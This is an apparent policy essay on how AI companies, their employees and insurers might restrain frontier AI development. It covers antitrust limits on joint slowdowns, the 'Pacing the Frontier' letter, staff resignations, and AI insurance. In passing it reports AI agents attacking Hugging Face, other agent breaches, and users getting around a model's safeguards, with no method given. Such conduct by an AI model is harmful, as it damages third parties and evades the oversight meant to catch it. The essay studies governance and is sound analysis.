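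Anthropic also acted alone. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its security was still not good enough. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes Amodei as saying the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". If so, it differs from the summer's pauses, which were used to fix known failures. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

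The company is also trying out its own waiting period of 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. The difference roughly reflects how much more restraint Anthropic says it would accept if its rivals had to do the same than it will accept alone. Investors are part of the reason for the gap. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before the share sale that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing their most advanced models.

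On 22 November, between Amodei's two essays, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published "Superintelligence is Arriving". VOA, the American public broadcaster, reports that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of AI a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He called on AI researchers to depart from the "default path". His warning was striking because it came two months after Zuckerberg's reply to Amodei.

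VOA's account does not show Wang asking for a law, a limit on training or a slower schedule at Meta. His choice of target may also reflect competition between the companies. Three days later, Axios reported that executives elsewhere were attacking an idea they associated with Anthropic, that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei denied holding this view. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that whatever the executives say about each other, they are all trying to replace human workers with machines, which nobody voted for.

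### Agreeing to slow down

One way companies act together is through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members exchange information about threats and weaknesses, support safety research and write guidance on testing. None of this limits what a member may train. Like the steelmakers' association Eurofer before production quotas became compulsory, the Forum brings competitors together but has no authority to restrain them.

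President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. All three concern how a company supervises itself. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

Embedded evaluators have gone further in practice. METR began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices after an agreement in October, and in November it published its finding that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The finding gave Anthropic's critics new material, so publishing it suggests that the evaluators have some independence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the employee-level access that both promised.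 Even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide has a reason to limit access, because outsiders could see its trade secrets.

An evaluator can tell whether a company has kept a promise to slow down, but rivals that make such a promise to each other may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or simply restrict output, as illegal regardless of their benefits.

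Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If it did, a safety justification would be unlikely to save the agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected such a defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is dangerous.

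The wording of an agreement matters, according to Holland & Knight. A court would view a promise by rivals to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own schedule. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research, but only partial cover for an agreement of the kind Amodei wants. American law therefore favours safety cooperation that limits nobody, and makes it harder to move from there to restraint. Haas expected joint work on one problem to create pressure for joint work on the next, but here lawyers advise the companies to stop before that next step.

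The government could remove the obstacle of competition law. Amodei's essay suggested that officials might mediate between the companies or waive the competition rules, and Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those that follow them a defence against competition claims. Using it to slow AI development would need a president who wanted a slowdown, and Trump rejected one within days of Amodei's essay. European steelmakers also needed public authority to limit production together in the 1980s, and they could do so because the European Commission ordered it.

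Companies can lawfully lobby together for legislation that would slow them all, and a statute is not an agreement between competitors. One company can also slow down by itself and tell the others that it has. In November OpenAI took a small step of this sort when it published figures on how much it had improved its pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and asked other companies to publish their figures to help track the pace. If they did, each company would know better whether its rivals were racing, which matters most in the middle range of the game.

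The most direct lawful route is therefore a statute. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation in Congress had largely stalled. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have joined calls for a bill, but the White House may be unreceptive.

### Rules that protect a lead

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler, whose *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. On this reading, AI companies ask for rules because rules would keep competitors out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies the argument to Anthropic. Large companies can pay for evaluators, audits and lawyers that a new company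 may not be able to afford, and heavy rules could also hold back the freely downloadable models that compete with Anthropic's paid ones.

The article also questions the evaluators' independence. It says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, a billion dollars over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The payments to Accenture are the more serious problem because they come directly from the company it evaluates, and Accenture could lose a large contract.

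The German steel executives Kriesberg interviewed about the Coal and Steel Community were happy to see competition limited, but they wanted the competitors to set the limits themselves. They disliked having a High Authority that could impose limits on them. If AI companies wanted rules mainly to protect their own position, they would probably prefer a similar arrangement, such as standards they write and a forum they run.

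Amodei's two essays differ by this test. In September he wanted companies to start setting standards together while laws were pending, and he asked for relief from competition rules so that they could agree on the pace, an idea similar to the German steelmakers'. His November principles would instead let a public authority stop Anthropic from training a model, and he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

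A company that prefers a public authority isn't necessarily acting in good faith, though. Voluntary steel quotas failed because the efficient mills of northern Italy stayed out, and compulsory quotas bound them. A leading company that wanted to restrain a fast follower would also want legally binding limits. Amodei similarly wants regulation to cover all American frontier companies because it would bind those that refuse to cooperate.

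In August, Amodei responded to the charge of protecting his company by saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones (Fortune, 2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. This answers the complaint about new companies reasonably well, but it is a weaker answer for Meta and others close to the frontier, which would be large enough for the rules to cover them.

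The November proposal gives Amodei a better defence. Its waiting period applies when a model is much more capable than earlier ones, so it would first affect whichever company was ahead. METR found that Anthropic gets much of its speed from using its own models in research, and the waiting period would delay that use. A company that cared only about its lead would have little reason to propose such a rule at home.

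His proposals do protect the American lead over China. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models. In the September essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he wanted to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". He argues that this lead makes slowing down safe because it gives the companies time to spare. Chinese officials have no reason to accept a plan that would slow Chinese companies much more than American ones.

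A company's conduct could show whether it sincerely supports limits or is trying to protect its lead. The strongest evidence would be if it backed a specific bill, with penalties, that would delay its own next model, and kept backing it after a rival had caught up. Anthropic's record counts against it here, because it gave up its pledge to pause when competition was close. A company could also fully adopt the rule it recommends to others, but Anthropic's 14 days fall well short of the 60 it recommends.

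Anthropic's position on state laws suggests otherwise. A company that wanted only light rules would ask Congress to override stricter state laws. In its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for a narrow override covering only the specific safety matters in a federal law. By November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. In the game, liability increases L because it makes the firm pay for harm to outsiders, so defending it would be odd for a company that aimed to race more cheaply than others.

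How companies comply with safety laws would also be evidence of their motives. Thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law but uses another, and doubts that a required risk report would stop a company determined to game it. Spending is evidence too, since AI companies and their investors fund campaigns against regulation as well as essays in favour of it. On balance, Anthropic's proposals go beyond what domestic self-interest would explain, while what it does on its own stays close to what competition allows. There is less evidence about the other companies because they have endorsed less.

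### What companies can withhold

Governments need several things that only the companies can give them, including access to models. Anthropic, for example, did not share Mythos 5.1 with the British institute. Companies are also the first to know when something goes wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two examples from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and it has not said whether it told the European AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The duty to report under the AI Act depends on the legal definition of a serious incident, and its scope is uncertain. A company that reads the definition narrowly can withhold information from a regulator without clearly breaking the law.

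Companies can use this kind of leverage more easily to resist limits than to obtain them. A company can make regulation harder by withholding information. To push a government towards regulation, it would have to refuse something the government wanted until a law was passed, and a rival would usually supply it instead. Several companies could refuse together, but competition law would again be a problem. In the 1980s a group of lawyers in Washington, DC, refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The city gave way, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price fixing. AI companies that jointly withdrew their services to make the government impose a slowdown would face a similar charge, even if they had a better motive.

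In June 2026, within days of Amodei's request for government power to block dangerous models, White House export controls forced Anthropic to shut down two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, officials said that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and the demonstration consisted of asking it to fix faulty code. Anthropic sent staff to Washington to negotiate, but a week later the models were still off. The government therefore already had a crude form of the power Amodei wanted, without the clear procedure he asks for in his November principles. The episode gives every company a reason to be careful about opposing the administration, including over a slowdown.

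The companies have some influence through the stock market, but it works against restraint. When Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive in November, the market fell so far that Trump intervened to have him reinstated, thezvi reports. A president who worries that much about share prices will be reluctant to approve a slowdown that investors expect to cut chip sales. Even Amodei's second essay affected prices. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the day it mentioned that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own.

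All of this leverage is national, but restraint between the United States and China would need companies on both sides. The Frontier Model Forum's founders and the signatories of the White House accord are American. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies made the closest thing to a common commitment, promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. One signatory, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, is Chinese. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the companies created no body to judge whether anyone had crossed one.

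Employees of American and Chinese companies also contributed to the Singapore research agenda, but they joined as researchers and agreed on questions to study. Amodei leaves dealings with China to governments. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, described his September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Chinese companies would find it hard to endorse a plan described that way, even if their engineers shared Amodei's fears.

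## Employees of AI companies

An engineer and a chief executive at the same AI company can both fear what they are building but have different interests. The executive answers to investors, while the engineer can leave for a rival or refuse a project. Staff are therefore the nearest equivalent to the unions in Haas's account, though their position is almost the reverse of what Kriesberg found in German coal and steel. The union leaders he interviewed had offices and committee seats, but few of their members cared about the Community. Many AI staff care a great deal about the race but have no organisation to bargain for them.

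Few people have trained a frontier model, and a company that loses some of them may take months to recover. Staff also see unreleased models and security failures before any regulator does. In September 2024, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let hundreds of engineers, including him, steal the company's best models. An outside tester would probably not have discovered this.

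American courts exempt unions that act in their members' own interest from antitrust liability under the Sherman Act, so staff who jointly refused to train a model would face less legal risk than companies that agreed to slow down. The exemption did not cover the Washington lawyers who lost their boycott case in 1990, because they were self-employed. It also does not apply when a union combines with some employers to restrain others, and it is less certain for a protest about safety than for one about pay.

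### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, AI company employees published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers argued that companies may soon automate AI research, that capabilities could then grow beyond anyone's ability to control them, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

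The employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi praises this choice in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an issue of the thezvi newsletter, because it let people sign without agreeing on whether the danger had already arrived. Signers' comments on the site show how much they disagreed. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

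The site listed 1,171 signers the next day, and Willison later counted 1,324. A copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 entries. Of these signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 included people at Thinking Machines, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. The list gives employers but not countries. It includes recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI appear near the top.

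OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter almost immediately. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

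The companies' support helps the letter in Washington because nobody there can dismiss it as a quarrel between staff and management. It also makes the letter weaker evidence of what staff would do against their employers. Signing a text that the chief executive has signed takes little courage, and the signers asked the companies for nothing. Meta's 62 signers may have risked more, and so may the 267 people who signed anonymously, nearly a quarter of the first day's list. Some of the anonymous signers perhaps just wanted privacy, but others probably thought a public signature could hurt them even at a company that agreed with the letter.

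Over the next two months, the United States made no commitment to build such tools. In September, after the debate had intensified considerably, President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed. The White House accord that month did not include the international effort the staff had requested.

### Earlier protests

Staff had put pressure on AI companies before, and the results depended heavily on what they asked for and what they threatened.

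| | Demand | Threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Leave a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage | Resignations, about a dozen of which happened | Google let the contract lapse in 2019 |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 staff would move to Microsoft | Altman returned within five days |
| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | Freedom to criticise employers over risks | None | A California law protected some disclosures from 2026 |
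| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | American support for tools to slow AI if necessary | None | Two employers endorsed it, but no limit followed |

About 4,000 Google employees signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. Google could grant their demand by itself, and the contract was worth little to it. The company also promised not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon used other contractors, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

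OpenAI's staff had much more power in 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with it, Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who wanted to follow him. Almost all the staff threatened to go, which would have left the company with few employees. They also had money at stake, because a planned share sale would have let them cash in some of their equity. Their threat was the most effective that AI staff have ever made, but it weakened a nonprofit board that existed partly to put safety above profit.

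It was also a threat to do the same work somewhere else. Researchers who want a slowdown can't use that threat, because taking their skills to a rival would keep the race going. Enough of them would have to stop working on frontier models altogether, at several companies at once.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2024 letter, six of them anonymously, The Hill reported. They complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault, and asked for an end to contracts that forbid criticism. OpenAI had released former staff from such terms a few weeks earlier, after reports that people who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned.

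### Resignations and warnings in 2026

Jacob Coxon, whose name is on the July list, resigned from Anthropic in early September. The 27-year-old British mathematician had spent three years working on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to the Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* from RMF24. He wrote in his resignation post, printed in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, that neither company was behaving responsibly. He thought avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and he asked other researchers to consider using the moment to demand different conditions.

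Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, contrasts him with employees who left earlier, whose shares had presumably vested after years of work. Giving up the shares made him harder to accuse of talking up the company, though he still held OpenAI equity, which he later pledged to donate, according to thezvi. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so.

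By 9 September his post had drawn more than 115 million views, and the heads of rival companies endorsed a slower pace within days. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* presents the resignation as a trigger for worries that already existed. That seems about right, since the July letter and the Hugging Face attack came first and Altman had already talked about slowing down. Coxon probably affected the timing of the executives' statements more than their opinions. His critics see a campaign by nonprofits that want regulation. Such groups did spread his message, but he says he decided alone and asked their advice afterwards.

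His departure hurt Anthropic through publicity rather than lost research, and later resignations like his will be less newsworthy. Joe Benton, his former teammate at the International Mathematical Olympiad, left more quietly in late August, moving from Anthropic's safety team to the evaluator METR. METR has since begun assessing Anthropic, and evaluators who have worked inside a company have a better idea of where to look.

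In November more than two dozen people told Axios about internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

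These sources were all anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many worked on the models or how typical they were. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Democrats could arrange that once they control Congress, because committees can issue subpoenas and a private confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from answering one.

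Coxon suggested demanding different conditions, which workers normally do through a union. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff wanted to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of Google's military work. In the United States a union would find it hard to bargain over the pace of AI, because employers must negotiate over pay, hours and working conditions but generally not over core business decisions, such as whether to train a new model. US labor law also excludes managers and supervisors, including many of the July letter's best-known signers.

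### Equity, secrecy and the law

Most AI researchers hold shares or options in their employer, so they lose money if a limit makes the company less valuable. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Five days later, on the morning of the Axios report about worried employees, the shares dipped below their offer price. One morning's trading is weak evidence that the report caused the dip, but any employee could see that a public warning might cost colleagues money.

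Equity can also make it easier to quit or speak out, because a researcher who can sell a few million dollars' worth of shares no longer needs the salary. Equity most discourages leaving or speaking out among new staff whose shares have not vested and staff who expect the share price to keep rising. Most foreign staff on American work visas also have sixty days to find another sponsor after leaving a job.

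Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say in private. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law, and in most of the country it is legal to train a dangerous model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents and they report to the authorities or inside the company. It does not protect a pre-training researcher who posts a warning online.

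The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law, protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. Now that Anthropic is listed, an employee who believes it has misled investors about safety can invoke the act. The act would not help an employee who thinks the company has described the danger honestly and is going ahead anyway.

Resignations over safety also remove people who would have objected inside the company, and their replacements may be less worried. Some safety researchers stay for that reason. The argument is sincere, but it also suits anyone who would rather keep the job, and staying helps only if those who stay can stop something the company would otherwise do.

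### Staff at Chinese companies

The July letter was a request to the American government, and no Chinese company employed a large group of its signers. Some signers still hoped for Chinese partners. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in each country see that people in the other also want to slow down. Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported the letter but wanted the United States to keep its edge.

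Chinese technology workers have protested collectively, but about their own working conditions. In 2019 programmers used GitHub to campaign against "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, and more than 200,000 accounts marked their support. Several Chinese companies' web browsers blocked the page. Two years later China's highest court declared such schedules illegal. This shows that Chinese staff can organise anonymously and that the state sometimes comes to agree with them, at least when existing law already supports their position.

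There is little comparable evidence on AI safety. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said at a government-backed conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and that technology companies should defend society. He was speaking for himself and mainly about jobs. Independent unions are illegal in China, and leaving is harder too. The Information, an American technology publication, reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Private dissent may be common, but foreigners have no good way to measure it, and an American official can reasonably doubt that employees in Hangzhou would match a walkout in San Francisco.

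### When models do the research

The July letter concerned the automation of AI research, which is the signers' own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote in his comment that the models do more of that work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote that he had stopped writing code and now gives Claude high-level instructions. Both men said they signed because of the danger to society, but staff also have a personal interest in limits on automated research, which would preserve their jobs and their power to withhold work.

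Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic cautioned that it had used its own models to rate who was leading. This is a company's estimate of its own progress, and outsiders would find the method hard to repeat. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which gives some independent support for the trend.

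If AI doubled the pace of research, and that pace were otherwise proportional to the number of researchers, a company that lost half its researchers in a walkout would still work as fast as it did with a full staff and no AI. Before automation, the same walkout would have halved its speed. Management would find the loss easier to bear with AI, particularly if rivals were also losing staff.

For a while, automating research could instead give employees more leverage. If a few dozen people supervise most of the research, they could stop much of it by leaving together, and they would be easier to organise than a thousand. But a company under pressure might respond by supervising its models less, which would make the walkout dangerous in the way its organisers feared. Anthropic's figure suggests that people still led about three-quarters of its research in August, down from almost all of it six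 months earlier.

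## Insurers and reinsurers

Insurers can sometimes stop an activity that no law forbids, because banks, landlords and large customers often require a business to carry insurance. If every insurer refuses to cover a company, it cannot replace them the way it can replace staff who quit. Insurers also lose money when their customers cause harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it. But that reason does not extend to losses above the policy limit, and insurers earn nothing from a technology that nobody uses.

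### How insurers influence their customers

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes the methods insurers can use. They can charge riskier customers more, make customers bear part of every loss, inspect the premises and demand precautions. They can also exclude certain kinds of harm, reject a claim if the customer broke the terms, or refuse to sell a policy. Cyber insurers, for example, often cover a business only if it requires a second proof of identity at login. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws, as they did for airbags. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the article.

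Insurance can also make customers careless, because somebody else pays for their accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. In the two-firm game, insurance lowers L, the loss a firm expects from racing, unless the premium rises with the danger. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's precautions outweigh the carelessness that insurance causes. Trout notes that critics have found insurers who underpriced risks to win business, or who taught customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information.

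Economists also distinguish care from activity. A driver's care is how cautiously he drives each mile, and his activity is how many miles he drives. Capability restraint is a limit on activity. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers can judge which AI companies are safer. Trout replies that insurers can at least see how large a company's operations are and which industries use its products, and can charge accordingly. Such pricing would make it more expensive to sell AI widely, but a company could still train a far more capable model and use it privately without paying more.

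Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. A local insurer that has covered a factory for $500 million might keep $50 million of the risk and pay a reinsurer to take the rest. The two largest reinsurers are Munich Re and Swiss Re. Reinsurers work across borders because disasters in different countries, such as a Japanese earthquake and a Florida hurricane, rarely strike together, so a company that collects premiums in many countries can afford a loss that would ruin an insurer in one. The same policy wording can therefore reach businesses in many countries without any legislature voting on it. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, a Swiss company with American insurance and a German manufacturer insured at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, could both face the same AI exclusion.

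### What a capped policy leaves out

Suppose a company's work carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If an insurer caps its policy at $1 billion, its expected payout is only $1 million a year, so the premium, before expenses and profit, reflects 1 per cent of the expected damage.

The cap reduces the reward for caution in the same proportion. If the company halved the chance of an accident, it would cut expected damage by $50 million a year but its own premium by only $500,000.

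| Policy limit | Insurer's expected cost per year | Share of the risk in the premium |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | 1% |
| $2 billion | $2 million | 2% |
| $20 billion | $20 million | 20% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | 100% |

Compulsory insurance would not change these figures by itself. Companies that preferred to go without would have to buy a policy, but if the law accepted a limit of $1 billion, each would still pay for only 1 per cent of its risk. Trout proposes minimum cover of about $2 billion for frontier developers. He estimates that commercial insurers could provide one company with at most about $20 billion, which would leave 80 per cent of the risk in the example outside the premium.

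Governments can provide a backstop, a promise to pay losses above what insurers cover. If the backstop is free, victims get paid but the company has no more reason to be careful than before, and perhaps less. If the government charges for it according to the danger, as Trout has suggested elsewhere, the charge would work as a tax on risk, and the company would pay close to the full $100 million.

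Even the full price might not slow a frontier AI company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or roughly $180 million a day, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An annual premium of $100 million would be about half a day's revenue. The premium would reach a tenth of revenue only if the yearly chance of the $100 billion accident were about 1 in 15, and an insurer who believed that would probably not sell the policy. Insurers therefore have more leverage when they refuse cover than when they price it, provided the law or customers won't let a company operate uninsured.

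Insurers also charge more for a new danger because they are unsure how large the risk is. Insurers told Trout that they might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year. On a $300 million policy, that is $18 million to $30 million a year, although the insurer's expected cost in the example is only $300,000. A company would notice a premium that large, but could not reduce it by being careful unless the insurer could tell that it was.

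### The market in late 2026

Most AI insurance is accidental. Ordinary business policies were written before anyone worried about AI agents and neither mention nor exclude them, which insurers call silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. Insurers also covered computer attacks by accident in the 2010s, then excluded them from general policies. Swiss Re made this comparison in a 2024 warning about AI that Trout cites.

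Exclusions for AI have come faster. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes three standard clauses that the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, published in January 2026. American insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover harm to outsiders. One removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. Another removes only the advertising claims, and the third applies to harm from a company's products and finished work. The insurer Berkley went further with what it calls an "absolute" exclusion, which applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone.

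Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing a clause lets an insurer use it, but Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that can use the Verisk clauses. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted.

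Specialist policies fill only part of the gap. Munich Re covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. AIUC and Testudo, a British start-up, both have links to Lloyd's. Insurers often decide whether to sell such a policy by running simulated tests of how often the system fails, so the buyer gets something like an audit. These tests are the closest insurers come to inspecting a model, but they examine the system a customer has bought and how the customer will use it. Some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude any system whose decisions the customer cannot explain.

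The frontier companies carry the usual corporate insurance. Testudo's chief executive told the Journal that they would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover for AI liabilities, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October, it warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the company could face large uninsured losses. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance had already failed to cover the full cost of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

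Insurers' refusal has not stopped Anthropic, which had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, more than any insurer would agree to pay it. Anthropic told investors that it could fall behind competitors by holding back a model, and no premium discount would make up for that, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

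The agent breaches of 2026 have drawn insurers' attention, but any resulting claims have attracted little notice. Verisk is considering a further optional exclusion for agents. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could strengthen September's voluntary accord. He argued that if a company's staff reported a safety problem internally, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to the company's directors, who would then have to pay personally for lawsuits against them. This would frighten directors more than a higher premium, but would also give them a reason to discourage written reports.

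Insurers already ask companies for more evidence, including evaluation results and records of human oversight. *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), Help Net Security's interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich, describes these requests and warns that a company's statements can become promises that an insurer later uses to reject a claim. Outside audits would make insurers less reliant on companies' own accounts. Illinois has introduced audit duties for AI, and California has introduced a registry of auditors. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers use audit results when they decide what to cover. An audit of safety procedures would show an insurer how carefully a company works, though not necessarily whether its next model is too capable to release.

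### What insurers want

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is the best evidence of what the industry wants, because its contributors include people from the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. It describes insurance as enabling new technology, and cites one survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors and another in which more than 90 per cent wanted insurance for it. Wider cover would let these businesses buy more AI, and the revenue would help developers train the next models. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* accordingly treats the exclusions as a problem to solve.

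Insurers also earn premiums from the construction of AI infrastructure, so they have little reason to ask for less of it. Aon calls data centres "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity", since each one has expensive buildings and chips that need insuring against fire and flood.

Insurers fear one kind of AI harm enough that they might support limits. They can absorb many separate accidents but not thousands at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80 per cent of the models businesses use, so a defect in one model could cause losses at many insured companies on the same day. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of an outside model provider, which protects insurers without making the provider any safer.

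### What insurance did for nuclear power

A government that wants a technology can step in when insurers will not cover it, as the United States did with nuclear power. In the 1950s American utilities largely refused to build reactors because they could not buy affordable insurance. Congress removed this restraint with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers pooled their money to provide $60 million of cover per plant, the government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped the operator's liability at the total. Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years but has extended it repeatedly, most recently until 2065.

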